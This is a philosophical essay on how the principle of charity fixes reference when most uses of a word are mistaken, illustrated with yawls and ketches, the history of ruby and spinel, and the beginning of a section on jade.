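# The principle of charity when most uses of a term are mistaken

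## How the use of a word is supposed to fix what it refers to

A visitor to a harbour calls ten boats "yawls", but seven of them are ketches, which also have two masts but carry the smaller one in a different place. Either the visitor has made seven mistakes about boats, or the word "yawl", as the visitor uses it, does not refer to yawls. The principle of charity is the best-known rule that philosophers of language have proposed for deciding such cases. Under this principle, an interpretation is better the more it makes the speaker's statements and beliefs true, or reasonable. Several philosophers use the principle to explain reference as well as to guide interpretation. They hold that a word refers to a particular thing, kind or property *because* that referent fits best with what speakers say and believe.

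The different versions of the principle rarely give different results when speakers mostly get things right. The results differ when most applications of a word are wrong. An application is an occasion on which a speaker says or judges that a particular thing is, or is not, of the kind the word names. One confused visitor matters little, but a whole trade may have been in the visitor's position for centuries, with nobody around who knew better.

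### From Wilson's rule to Lewis's constraints

N. L. Wilson introduced the principle in 1959 as a rule that a proper name refers to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. If a speaker makes five statements using the name "Peter", four of them true of one man and two true of another, the name refers to the first man. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, points out that Wilson meant this as part of an account of how words "hook up to things". The rule is therefore supposed to determine what the name refers to, rather than help an interpreter guess at a reference that something else has already fixed.

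W. V. Quine took up the rule a year later in *Word and Object* and adapted it for translators. His maxim was that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". He later put it as "Save the obvious", meaning that a translation should make the sentences everyone assents to without hesitation come out true. If people standing in the rain refuse to assent to a sentence, "It is raining" is probably a bad translation of it. This is sensible, but it doesn't help much in the harbour, because the difference between a yawl and a ketch is not obvious to most people. Jackman complains more generally that Quine's maxim offers little guidance on the words in our non-obvious beliefs.

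Donald Davidson built a theory of meaning around charity. His "radical interpreter" knows neither what a speaker means nor what the speaker believes, and has to work out both from which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. Not knowing one makes it hard to work out the other. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson 1973) gives the example of a companion who calls a passing ketch a yawl. He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word differently. Davidson thought the second more plausible if the companion's eyesight is good and his view clear. To get started, the interpreter assumes that the speaker mostly agrees with him. He assigns each sentence a truth condition that he himself believes is met when the speaker holds the sentence true, and then makes allowances for simplicity and for errors he can explain.

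Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, uses a toy language to show how this works. The interpreter notices that people hold "Asa runs" true when Asa runs. He then looks for a few axioms that entail the right truth condition for this sentence and for indefinitely many others. These might be that "Asa" refers to Asa, and that a name followed by "runs" makes a true sentence if and only if the thing named runs. Claims about reference are steps in deriving truth conditions, so the evidence bears on single words only through whole sentences.

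David Lewis posed the problem more broadly. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He proposed six constraints:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to.
- Rationalisation: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
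- Truthfulness: he takes part in a convention of speaking truthfully and expecting the same of others.
- Generativity: finite and fairly simple rules give his sentences their meanings.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes.
- The triangle principle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether one states them in his language or in ours.

He doubted that Davidson's procedure was adequate, mostly because it makes no use of truthfulness, but also because it doesn't use Karl's behaviour outside speech to constrain the beliefs attributed to him.

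Lewis's charity also differs from Wilson's. Lewis preferred to suppose that some single method of learning from evidence leads from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. An interpreter should therefore attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made in his place, whereas a cruder version of charity would simply give him our beliefs, as far as the other constraints allow. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, stresses that the goal of Lewis's kind of charity is rationality, not truth.

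Suppose the harbour visitor had a guidebook that captioned a picture of a ketch "yawl". Seven mistakes are then about what we would expect from a sensible reader, so attributing them to him is not uncharitable. A rule that only counts truths can't take the guidebook into account. But Lewis's charity doesn't by itself show that the seven uses are mistakes, since a reader who had learned "yawl" as a word for ketches would be just as reasonable. We need the other constraints to settle that, above all truthfulness, because it ties the visitor's word to the expectations of the people he talks to.

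Nine years later, Lewis (1983) argued in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that the right interpretation of Karl comes from the scheme that does best over Karl's whole kind, even if it does badly for Karl. He compared Karl to a defective pocket calculator, whose internal states we read as we read the same states in every other calculator of that model, whatever they do in this one. But Lewis added that such exceptions "cannot be too common". He was writing about mental states, and if the point carries over to words, it helps with one confused visitor among competent sailors but not with a community in which nearly everybody makes the same mistake.

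Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour alone, while Lewis's starts from all the physical facts. Chalmers (2025) draws this contrast in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* to propose a third project, which starts from the computational facts about an AI system.

### Counting applications

One formula covers most of the rules that work by counting. Take a candidate referent $c$, one of the things a theory has to choose among, and let $t_i(c)$ be 1 if application number $i$ comes out true when the word refers to $c$, and 0 if it comes out false. Give each application a weight $w_i$. Then

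$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_i w_i \, t_i(c)$$

so the score of a candidate is the total weight of the applications that are true of it. Wilson's rule is the special case in which every weight is 1 (and in which the things counted are statements containing a name). Other philosophers give more weight to experts, or to beliefs that the speaker would be slow to give up. Lewis's improved charity fits the formula badly: whether an error is excusable depends on what one takes the word to mean, so the weight would have to vary with the candidate as well as with the application.

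People often confuse two standards for choosing a referent from the candidates' scores. On the maximising standard, the word refers to the candidate that makes more applications true than any rival does, even if that is fewer than half. On the majority standard, it refers to the candidate of which more than half of the applications are true. In Jackman's example, a speaker has fifteen beliefs about "Aristotle", of which seven are true of one man and no more than six are true of anyone else. By the majority standard, the name refers to nobody, because fewer than eight of the beliefs are true of any one person. By Wilson's maximising rule, it refers to the man of whom seven are true, even though the speaker's other eight beliefs about him are false.

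More than one candidate can also pass the majority test. Suppose that in the "Peter" case three of the five statements had been true of a third man. He would have passed along with the man who fits four, and only the maximising standard would have chosen between them. So the majority standard can yield no referent, or several, while the maximising standard gives exactly one unless there is a tie. But that referent may fit very poorly, because the maximising standard doesn't guarantee that speakers are mostly right about anything.

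The two standards agree about the harbour visitor, at least if yawl and ketch are the only candidates. Seven of his uses are correct if "yawl" means ketch, and three are correct if it means yawl. By simple counting, then, his word refers to ketches, and he was wrong the three times he pointed at a real yawl, though most people would find this verdict odd if he had learned the word from sailors and meant to use it as they do.

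### Why an unrestricted rule never finds error

Nothing so far limits the candidates to yawl and ketch. Let $A$ be the set of exactly the ten boats that the visitor called "yawls". If "yawl" refers to the boats in $A$, he was right every time he said "that is a yawl". He was also right every time he said "that is not a yawl", provided he never both applied and denied the word to the same boat. $A$ then gets the highest possible score. The same construction works for any speaker and any word, so under a maximising rule with no limit on candidates, no use ever counts as a mistake. $A$ also meets the majority standard.

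It also doesn't settle whether the word applies to future boats. Any set that includes the ten boats and excludes the ones he rejected does as well as $A$, but these sets differ in whether they include the next boat to sail in. One of them, "yawl or ketch", is a less contrived candidate. It is a disjunctive referent, a candidate made by joining kinds, and it too turns all seven of the visitor's mistakes into correct applications.

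Changing the weights does not help if only applications count. $A$ makes every application true, so it gets the full total under any weighting, and giving some applications no weight only produces a tie. Weights matter once other beliefs also count, because a contrived candidate can make those beliefs false. Jackman describes a man who feels drips from air conditioners as he walks down the street and says "It is raining". If "rain" covered such drips, more of his remarks would be true. But he also believes that rain does not come from air conditioners, and if he saw the water leave the machine he would say "That's not rain". He would hold on to these beliefs, so on Jackman's weighted version of charity they outweigh a few remarks in the street, and the remarks are mistaken.

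This works as long as the other words in those beliefs keep their usual meanings. It can fail if an interpreter is free to reinterpret every word at once. Båve notes in *Charity and Error-Theoretic Nominalism* that if truth were the only constraint on interpretation, we could take every sentence to mean that 1 = 1, and nobody would ever be wrong.

Williams describes a subtler trick, which doesn't change the truth conditions of sentences. If "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend, and "runs" applies to anyone who is the best friend of a runner, then "Asa runs" is still true exactly when Asa runs, provided no two people share a best friend. Any one-to-one reshuffling of the things in the world can be used to reinterpret a whole language this way, so a rule that scores sentences by their truth gives the same result for the reshuffled reference as for the ordinary kind. Davidson accepted the consequence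 that there is no fact about which scheme of reference is correct.

For "yawl" to have a definite referent and the visitor to be able to misapply it, a theory of reference must either restrict the candidate referents or consider something besides whether applications of the word are true. By 1983 Lewis had added a preference for natural properties, which mark real similarities among things.

### Davidson on massive error

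Davidson gave an argument that seems to rule out speakers who are mostly mistaken. An interpreter can't identify a speaker's beliefs without knowing what the speaker's words mean, and can't learn what the words mean without assuming something about the beliefs. The only workable assumption is broad agreement. The interpreter has to match the speaker's sentences with his own on that basis before he can call any belief false, so he can identify errors only against a background of things the speaker has right. Davidson concluded that we must count other people "right in most matters" if we are to understand them at all, and that making a speaker wrong about nearly everything would not count as interpreting him.

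So far, charity only makes the speaker agree with the interpreter, who could be wrong too. Davidson's later work adds a step to close this gap, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Any utterance has many causes. The interpreter picks out the one that both he and the speaker are responding to, and that shared cause helps to give the utterance its content. If beliefs get their contents in this way, a person's beliefs about the world cannot all be false. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objected that traditional sceptical worries, such as those about the external world, could then not even arise, which he thought absurd. Davidson would hardly have counted this as an objection, since one of his aims was to answer the sceptic.

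Even if the argument is sound, it is about a speaker's beliefs taken together. Suppose the harbour visitor has ten thousand beliefs, and two hundred of them involve the word "yawl". If all two hundred are false and the rest are true, 98 per cent of his beliefs are still true. Båve makes the same point in general terms. A speaker can meet any required share of true beliefs, short of all of them, and still be mostly wrong within one area of talk. This is compatible with Davidson's own view of error, since the abstract of Davidson (2001), *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics*, allows that error can be local and denies only that it can be "massive or total".

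Davidson did sometimes claim more. Stoutland's *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II* quotes a passage in which he held that a person needs endless true beliefs about a subject matter before having any belief about it, true or false. This requirement applies to each topic separately, so true beliefs about the weather can't make up for errors about boats. But the visitor can probably meet it. He may know that yawls float, have two masts, carry sails, need crews, cost money, and so on without end, and still point at the wrong boats. He needs true beliefs about yawls, but most of them don't have to be of the form "that one is a yawl".

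One of Davidson's examples looks like a counterexample to this tolerance. A man says there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator, then adds that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and pleasant juice, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. Past some point, he must mean "orange". The case is persuasive because "orange" makes nearly everything he says true, while "hippopotamus" makes nearly all of it false. This reasoning relies on the maximising standard, which gets little support from the unintelligibility of massive error. As Jackman observes, an argument that beliefs must be *mostly* true gives no reason to choose the interpretation with the *most* truths over another that also makes them mostly true.

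### An argument that charity fails for some words

The principle of charity would have to apply to each word separately to rule out that most uses of a single word are mistaken. Båve formulates a version on which an interpretation is acceptable only if, for each expression, it makes true a sufficiently high share of the accepted sentences containing that expression. He argues that this principle is most probably false.

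Båve's argument relies on a dispute in metaphysics. Realists believe in abstract objects, such as properties and numbers. The nominalists he has in mind deny that these exist, and conclude that most everyday statements that purport to name them are untrue. Realists accept that if a thing is round, then roundness is a property of it, but these nominalists reject the inference. The two sides seem to mean the same by "property", since otherwise they would not be disagreeing. So one side must be badly and repeatedly wrong in what it says with the word, which the word-by-word principle implies is impossible. A defender of the principle could reply that the two sides mean different things by the word. Båve answers that both are disposed to accept the inference, but the nominalists' philosophical views keep them from doing so. He grants that this is controversial.

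He also mentions a simpler case, though he does not rest his argument on it. The Vikings accepted many sentences about Odin, and too few of them were true for the principle to be satisfied. It would seem to follow that they could not have used "Odin" as a name that they wrongly believed to refer to someone. This seems to me-

and presumably to most readers-the wrong result, since people plainly can worship a god who does not exist and call him by name. One could restrict the principle to words that do have referents, but then it would no longer count against the nominalists.

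None of this is a problem for the maximising standard, which requires only that an interpretation get the best available score. If there are no abstract objects, the best available interpretation of "property" may make most of what people say with the word untrue. That is a bigger problem for the majority standard, which sets a threshold that each word must meet separately.

How much trouble this causes depends on the kind of error. The nominalists' charge is that a word fails to refer, whereas the harbour visitor's word refers to a real kind of boat but the visitor applies it to the wrong boats. Båve says that one cannot reasonably interpret people as massively wrong in this second way. Yet he also endorses an example of Colin McGinn's that seems to show the opposite. In it, ancient people think the stars are holes in the dome of the sky, with light shining through from outside. They are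 wrong about what stars are, but they are still talking about stars. Their case differs somewhat from the visitor's, because they point at the right things and describe them wrongly, while the visitor may describe yawls correctly and point at ketches.

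## Ruby and spinel: two minerals sold under one name

The gem trade may have made the harbour visitor's mistake on a much larger scale. Several of the most famous "rubies" in crown jewels are spinels, a different mineral that can have the same red colour. European scientists did not separate the two until 1783. If people before then applied "ruby" to spinels more often than to rubies, a rule that counts true applications oddly implies that "ruby" meant spinel, and that people who called real rubies "rubies" were mistaken.

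Whether people did talk that way is a historical question. It is at best half right that everyone confused ruby and spinel until scientists told them apart, as the usual story has it.

### Two red stones

Ruby is the red variety of corundum, an aluminium oxide whose blue variety is sapphire. Spinel is a magnesium aluminium oxide. A little chromium turns either mineral red. The gemmologist Daver points out in *A case of mistaken identity* that they also tend to occur in the same deposits. Their crystals have different shapes, and spinel typically grows as an octahedron, like two pyramids joined at the base. But the Gemological Institute of America notes that miners often find both stones as rounded, water-worn pebbles, which can look much the same. Spinels can also grow larger than most rubies, which matters for the history because kings collected large stones and chroniclers wrote about them.

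Lotus Gemology's *Al-Bīrūnī* (2026), by three gem specialists, includes a photograph of nine red stones from Burma and invites readers to sort the rubies from the spinels. The caption counts five rubies and four spinels, but the answer at the end of the article lists four rubies and five spinels, so one of the two is presumably a slip.

Mineralogists distinguished ruby from spinel by the geometry of their crystals. In 1669 Nicolas Steno discovered that the angles between the faces of a quartz crystal are the same whatever its size. Jean-Baptiste Louis Romé de l'Isle, a French mineralogist, applied this to many other minerals. He measured the angles between faces with a contact goniometer, which Arnould Carangeot had designed and built for the purpose. In 1783 Romé de l'Isle concluded that corundum and spinel were different minerals because their crystals had different forms.

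Chemists then confirmed that ruby and spinel are different minerals. Martin Klaproth published an analysis of ruby and "ruby spinel" in 1789, and in 1797 he showed that spinel contains magnesium, which clearly distinguishes it from corundum. Louis-Nicolas Vauquelin analysed "ruby spinel" the same year. A year later, Charles Greville and the Count de Bournon formally defined corundum as a mineral species.

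### The mines of Badakhshan

Most of the large historical spinels probably came from Badakhshan, a mountainous region now divided between Afghanistan and Tajikistan. Hughes's *Ruby & Spinel of Afghanistan* collects the written accounts of its mines, the earliest of which are by tenth-century Arabic writers. According to a Persian legend, an earthquake split a mountain open and exposed pink gems the size of eggs. Local women tried to get dye out of them, failed, and threw them away. Jewellers later recognised their value, but the stones were so soft that lapidaries couldn't polish them until somebody tried iron pyrites.

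Marco Polo, who passed near the mines in the thirteenth century, reported that the local king had a monopoly and that anyone else who dug there risked death. The king sent most of the stones to other rulers as gifts or tribute and sold only a few, because he feared that free digging would make them too common and destroy their price. This helps explain how so many spinels from one remote valley ended up in royal treasuries.

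The trade name for red spinels was "balas ruby". Ibn Battuta, the fourteenth-century Moroccan traveller, wrote that Badakhshan had given its name to a ruby called *badakhshi*, which common people pronounced *balakhshi*. GIA instead traces the name to the town of Balkh, and Rapaport's *In the Spinel of Things* repeats a suggestion that it comes from a Sanskrit word for the crimson morning sun. Ibn Battuta's explanation is the most convincing because he wrote while the name was in use.

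Calling a red spinel a "balas ruby" is not obviously a mistake. People who use the name "sea lion" don't think the animal is a lion, and a merchant who ordered a balas ruby and received a red spinel from Badakhshan got what he had ordered. GIA calls the name "somewhat incorrect", which is fair if "ruby" has its ordinary meaning there, but whether it does is the question at issue.

Medieval Europeans at least treated the balas as distinct from the ruby. Albertus Magnus, the thirteenth-century theologian, called it the female of the carbuncle, an old name for the ruby, and added that some people thought it was the carbuncle's house. An English poem, *The Court of Love*, lists the ruby, emerald, balas and turquoise as four stones. Neither author says that a balas is a ruby from somewhere else.

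### The Black Prince's Ruby

The best-known spinel is the Black Prince's Ruby, an uncut stone about five centimetres long at the front of Britain's Imperial State Crown. Daver puts its weight at about 170 carats, while Hughes, in *Spinel*, puts it nearer 140.

According to the traditional story, Peter the Cruel of Castile killed Abu Said of Granada in the 1360s and seized his jewels. In 1367 he gave an egg-sized red stone to Edward of Woodstock, the "Black Prince", in payment for military help. Henry V wore it on his helmet at Agincourt in 1415 and survived a blow from a French battle-axe. GIA presents the part about Edward as fact in one of its popular guides.

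The jewellery historian Jack Ogden examined the legend in 2020 and found no clear evidence connecting this stone with Edward. According to GIA's summary of his article, Edward probably acquired one or more large red spinels from Spain, but nobody linked him to this one until the 1760s, when somebody claimed to recognise it in a portrait. The claim had no good support then, and others later disputed it. Daver accepts Ogden's point, though she writes that the stone received its present name in 1569, which is hard to reconcile with his account.

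So even for the most celebrated stone, historians can't say with confidence which early documents describe it, but the documents do show something about how people used the word "ruby". Daver mentions that registers from a valuation in 1377 list several Spanish "ruby balas" among the English crown jewels. If so, the clerks used the trade's name. Two centuries later Elizabeth I showed the Scottish envoy James Melville what he called "a fair ruby, great like a racket-ball". By the traditional account, this was the same celebrated stone. If that is right, Melville misapplied the word, at least by modern standards, to a stone that earlier clerks had named correctly. One envoy is too little evidence to generalise from, but courtiers may well have lost a distinction that valuers had made.

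Other famous "rubies" also turned out to be spinels. A 398-carat "ruby" went into the Russian imperial crown in 1762, and Romé de l'Isle identified it as a spinel in 1783. The Timur Ruby, which weighs about 352 carats and belongs to the British monarch, was thought to be a ruby until 1851.

### Who could tell the stones apart

GemGuide's *Gem Focus* (2019), a trade publication, calls it a misconception that nobody knew the difference between ruby and spinel before modern gemmology, and attributes the spread of this misconception to the tale of the Black Prince's Ruby. The evidence that people knew the difference earlier is strong for Arabic and Persian.

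Medieval Islamic authors had separate words for the two minerals. According to Penn Museum's *Islamic Gemstones and Gemology*, they called corundum *yaqut* and spinel *la'l*. A ruby was a red *yaqut* and a sapphire a blue one. Since a ruby looks much more like a red spinel than like a sapphire, people who grouped it with sapphire can't have been sorting by colour alone.

Al-Biruni, a scholar from Central Asia born in 973, compared the weight of each stone with the weight of the water it displaced. He reported that 100 mithqals of blue sapphire (a mithqal is a little over four grams) displace 25¼ mithqals of water, and the same weight of spinel just under 28. These figures give specific gravities of about 3.96 and 3.58. Modern reference values are 3.90 to 4.00 for corundum and 3.58 to 3.61 for spinel, so he could have separated the two reliably about seven and a half centuries before Romé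 de l'Isle. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, his book on precious stones has separate entries for ruby, spinel and garnet.

Others besides al-Biruni knew this. Abu'l-Fazl, who described the administration of the Mughal emperor Akbar in sixteenth-century India, copied al-Biruni's table next to his account of the coinage and the treasuries. Penn Museum infers that where look-alike stones differed much in price, a court would have had them tested, or at least could have. According to Al-Furqan's *Javāher Nāme-Ye Neẓāmi*, a medieval Persian gem book by a lapidary whose father and son were in the same trade has a separate entry for *bijade*, a red stone that resembled the balas. A Persian text that James Prinsep published in 1832 reports that people at first valued *la'l* above *yaqut*, then valued it less when they found its colour and hardness inferior.

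Local people also sometimes identified stones more accurately than geologists did. In 1879 a British officer visited mines at Jegdalek, near Kabul, and sent two stones that the local people called *yakut* to the Geological Survey of India. Valentine Ball, a geologist with long experience of the Survey, reported that they were spinels. Hughes notes that a later analysis, which F. R. Mallet reported in 1887, showed that they were rubies.

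Other people often made mistakes. According to the Penn Museum, a layman can't tell ruby from red spinel, tourmaline or the lighter red garnets, whether in tenth-century Nishapur or twentieth-century New York. Chroniclers were often laymen. One of them credits the caliph Harun al-Rashid with a red *yaqut* of 14½ mithqals, or more than 300 carats. No gem-quality ruby close to that size has ever been found, so the chronicler was almost certainly using the wrong word for a spinel.

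The evidence for Europe is thinner. Richard Eden wrote in 1555 of "an other kynde of Rubies which wee caule Spinelle". Later in the century Richard Hakluyt's collection of voyages described an island with a great store of "rubies, saphires, and spinelles", as if spinels were not rubies. Both passages show that English writers had a separate name for some of the stones, but not that a London jeweller could tell spinels from rubies. The specialists at Lotus Gemology know of no European writer on gems who measured properties such as hardness before Anselmus Boetius de Boodt published a five-level hardness scale in 1609.

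### Were most applications mistaken?

Nobody appears to have counted past applications of "ruby", and it is hard to see how anyone could. Most of the talk about the stones left no record, and surviving records often can't be matched to a stone, partly because owners restrung and recut their stones.

Counting stones would not settle the matter, because most uses of the word "ruby" could easily have been about spinels even if most of the stones people called rubies were rubies. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Crown Jewels of Persia* describes a nineteenth-century Persian crown with some 1,500 red stones, of which a few dozen large ones are spinels and the rest are rubies. Someone who pointed at each stone once and said "ruby" would have been right at least nineteen times out of twenty, but people talk about the huge stone at the top, which is a 120-carat spinel.

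Some gemmologists go further and credit spinel with the word's fame. Vincent Pardieu and T. Farkhodova subtitled a 2019 article on the stones of Tajikistan "The Gem that Made Famous the Word 'Ruby'". That is plausible for European courts, since many of the great royal "rubies" are spinels. But spinel could have made the word famous even if most uses of it referred to other stones. The word comes from the Latin for "red", which favours neither mineral.

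Translators also introduced some of the apparent errors. Heinrich Blochmann, who translated Abu'l-Fazl into English in 1873, kept the word *yaqut* for corundum but rendered *la'l* as "ruby". The English text therefore has a misapplied "ruby" in al-Biruni's table of specific gravities, where the original is correct. Similarly, the English version of Ibn Battuta has "the ruby called badakhshi".

On this evidence, the premise is probably false for specialists writing in Arabic and Persian, who had separate words for the two minerals and could test the stones. It may be true of European talk about large royal gems before 1783, but nobody has shown it. The philosophical question doesn't depend on whether the premise is true, because the trade could have been wrong most of the time, and a theory of reference should give a sensible result in that case. All the numbers from here on are invented.

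### Scattered and systematic error

Suppose that people have applied the word "ruby" 100 times: 35 times to corundum, 25 to spinel, 20 to garnet and 20 to red glass. If "ruby" refers to corundum, 65 of these applications are false. By the majority standard, then, it doesn't refer to corundum or to any other single kind on the list. By the maximising standard, it refers to corundum, because 35 true applications are more than any other kind would give, even though about two in three applications are false.

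Suppose 35 of the applications are still to corundum, but the other 65 are all to spinel. Taking "ruby" to mean spinel would then make 65 applications true, compared with 35 for corundum, so spinel would be the better interpretation by both standards. The conclusion would be that "ruby" means spinel, and that the 35 people who applied it to a piece of red corundum were mistaken.

What separates the two cases is the distribution of the errors. In the first they are scattered over several wrong kinds, and in the second they are systematic and always fall on the same one. We can say how much this matters. Suppose that a share $p$ of the applications fall on corundum and the rest divide evenly among $k$ other kinds. Each rival then gets $(1-p)/k$, and corundum wins if

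$$p > \frac{1-p}{k}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With one wrong kind, corundum needs more than half of the applications. If the mistakes are spread evenly, it needs more than a quarter with three wrong kinds and just over a tenth with nine. The maximising standard therefore works well when careless speakers make scattered mistakes, but badly when a good imitation accounts for most of the mistakes. The history of ruby looks more like the second case. Red spinel has the same colouring agent as ruby and occurs in the same gravels, and the trade gave it a name with "ruby" in it.

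### What denials add

So far the count has included only occasions when someone called a stone a ruby. Denials count too, and "that is not a ruby" is true if the stone is not one of the things "ruby" refers to.

If we add 40 denials to the systematic case, all of them about spinels, there are 140 applications to score. The denials may have come from a few dealers who noticed that some of the stones were softer and rejected them.

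| Candidate referent | True when people said "ruby" (of 100) | True when people said "not a ruby" (of 40) | Total (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corundum | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Spinel | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| Corundum or spinel | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Corundum has overtaken spinel after only 31 denials, although people still called spinels "ruby" more often than they called corundum "ruby". A modest number of careful denials can outweigh many careless sales, even if each denial counts for no more than each sale.

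But the disjunctive referent "corundum or spinel" does better than both. It makes every use of "ruby" true and only the 40 denials false. On this reading, nobody mistook a spinel for a ruby, because spinels were rubies, and the only people who were wrong were the dealers who could tell the two minerals apart. It also passes the majority test, as does corundum with 75 out of 140.

Corundum would win outright only if there were more than 65 denials, since with $d$ denials it scores $35+d$, while the disjunctive candidate stays at $100$. That threshold is the number of times people called a spinel a ruby. Both candidates make the 35 correct uses true, so the result depends only on whether people looking at a spinel said "ruby" or "not a ruby" more often.

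The same holds for any number of kinds. Let $a_k$ be the number of times people applied the word to things of kind $k$, and $d_k$ the number of times they denied it of such things. If a candidate may be any combination of kinds, its score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k \in c} a_k + \sum_{k \notin c} d_k .$$

Each kind adds $a_k$ if the candidate includes it and $d_k$ if it does not. The best candidate therefore includes exactly those kinds to which people applied the word more often than they denied it (ties can go either way). So under a maximising rule with all combinations allowed, people can never be wrong in most of their judgements about any one kind. For example, spinels would count as rubies if most people who looked at one called it a ruby.

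This also undoes the earlier result about scattered error. Corundum won the first example with 35 because its rivals were all single kinds. Speakers there made no denials, so "corundum, spinel, garnet or glass" scores 100. Corundum can win only if something excludes or penalizes such combinations, and the usual proposal is that they are too unnatural to be good referents.

The number of denials in the real history depends on how one reads it. Few people would have bothered to write down "that is not a ruby". A dealer who recognised a spinel would have called it a balas, or a *la'l*. In Arabic and Persian this probably amounts to a denial, since the gem books treat *yaqut* and *la'l* as different stones. Al-Kindi, the ninth-century philosopher whose lost work on gems al-Biruni quotes, came close to making the point generally. He wrote that a stone which loses its redness in the fire is not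 a ruby, but that a stone which keeps it may not be one either, since iron stays red too. The English usage is less clear. Hakluyt's traveller apparently meant that a stone was not a ruby when he called it a spinel, while Eden used the word for a kind of ruby.

The compound name makes this worse. Suppose that 45 of the 65 applications to spinel were in fact uses of "balas ruby", and only 20 were uses of "ruby" alone. Leave out the 40 denials. There are then three ways to count:

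- If a balas ruby is a kind of ruby, nothing changes, and spinel beats corundum by 65 to 35.
- If "balas ruby" is a separate name, like "sea lion", the 45 uses drop out, and corundum wins by 35 to 20.
- If "balas ruby" meant "only a balas, not a true ruby", the 45 uses become denials. Corundum then scores 80, spinel 20, and "corundum or spinel" 55.

The speakers say the same words about the same stones in every count. Choosing among these counts requires already knowing whether people took the balas to be a ruby, which is most of what the counting was meant to establish.

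People can also wrongly deny that a stone is a ruby. When Ball reported that the Jegdalek stones were spinels, he in effect denied that two real rubies were rubies. Such denials count against corundum as the meaning of "ruby", just as denials that spinels are rubies count in its favour.

### Errors that anyone would have made

Some mistakes arguably shouldn't count as evidence of what a word means. A fourteenth-century merchant might buy a polished red stone as a "ruby" from a reputable dealer, with no way to weigh it in water to measure its density. If the stone is a spinel, any sensible person in his place would have made the same mistake, and it seems perverse to count it as evidence that his word meant spinel. An interpreter shouldn't choose a meaning for "ruby" just to make such a belief true.

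In 1973, the American philosopher Richard Grandy developed this idea into a rival to charity, the principle of humanity. Under this principle, interpreters should look for the pattern of beliefs, desires and circumstances that most resembles our own. They should ask what they would have believed with the other person's evidence. If they would have made the same mistake, attributing it to that person does not count against an interpretation.

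Lewis's charity, which aims at reasonable beliefs rather than true ones, works in much the same way. In a 1983 passage that Weatherson quotes, Lewis called it "sophisticated" charity, or "humanity", and wrote that it calls for "imputations of error if he has lived under deceptive conditions". Charity of this kind sometimes requires an interpreter to attribute mistakes, rather than merely permitting it. If a man's surroundings have misled him, an interpretation that makes all his beliefs true is worse, because it gives him beliefs that his evidence did not support.

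The gem market looks like a clear case of deceptive conditions. Buyers saw two minerals with the same colour and often the same worn shape, sold under overlapping names, and had to rely on sellers who might not have known the difference themselves. A Mughal treasurer with al-Biruni's table to hand had less excuse for a mistake than the chronicler who wrote about the caliph's enormous *yaqut*, but for most buyers most of the time, taking a spinel for a ruby was reasonable. The number 65 therefore loses its force, and "ruby" could have referred to corundum throughout, however many spinels people sold under the name.

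But as with the harbour visitor's guidebook, an excuse for the mistakes doesn't show that they were mistakes. Suppose "ruby" simply meant "red gem". The merchant then believes that he has bought a red gem, which is reasonable, since he can see that the stone is red, and also true. If "ruby" meant corundum, he believes that he has bought a piece of corundum, or at least a stone of the same kind as certain others, which is reasonable but false. The principle of humanity gives us no reason to prefer either interpretation, because both make his belief reasonable. If we score interpretations by how many of the 100 applications they make *reasonable*, "red gem", corundum and even spinel all get 100, because someone who meant spinel could sensibly have mistaken 35 rubies for spinels.

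The conditions were deceptive about which mineral the merchant had bought, but not about its colour. Whether they deceived him therefore depends on whether his word was about minerals. That is the point at issue, so we can't assume that they did.

Lewis's other constraints don't obviously help. He also required an interpretation to fit what typically causes a belief. For example, if round things before the eyes typically cause some state of mind, that state is a good candidate for the experience of something round. The sight of a transparent red stone, whatever its chemistry, typically caused people to think "ruby", which points towards "red gem" if it points anywhere. Lewis added a bias towards sensible categories, so that people who have seen many green emeralds count as believing that emeralds are green, and not that they have some gerrymandered property that agrees with green in every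 case so far. But "red gem" isn't gerrymandered in that way. Weatherson himself observes that people generalise about colours easily, even though things of the same colour may have little else in common.

What people wanted from the stones might be a better clue, though the evidence is mixed. Penn Museum describes a medieval Persian gold bracelet with a garnet on one side of the clasp and a pink sapphire on the other. Between them, where the design called for a turquoise, the jeweller put quartz with a turquoise-coloured glaze. He evidently cared about colour and not much about minerals. If he had a word for the pinkish-red stones in his workshop, "red gem" could be a good translation of it. But the buyers who marked down *la'l* after learning that it was softer than *yaqut* cared about more than colour.

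Informed denials would also help show what "ruby" meant. Suppose a dealer tests a spinel, finds it too soft, and says "not a ruby". If "ruby" meant "red gem", he is looking at a red gem and denying that it is one. That mistake is hard to excuse under the principle of humanity, so such remarks count against "red gem" in a way that careless sales don't count against "corundum". But they don't single out "corundum", since "hard, heavy red gem" fits them just as well. They also require someone who can tell the stones apart. In a market without such people, buyers who meant "corundum" and buyers who meant "red gem" would have bought the same stones, paid the same prices and used the same word, and both would have been behaving sensibly.

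## Jade: when a second mineral took the same name

Chinese jade carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years when a second stone, jadeite, began to arrive from Burma. Unlike most buyers who took a spinel for a ruby, the carvers could tell the two stones apart. Yet the old word *yu*, which translators usually render as "jade", came to cover both.

Philosophers discuss jade mainly because of the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed around 1970. On this theory, a word for a natural kind refers to whatever shares an inner nature with certain samples, regardless of what speakers believe about them. This seems to avoid the trouble with counting true applications, because a good set of samples could fix what a word refers to before anyone misapplies it.

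### Two stones and two words

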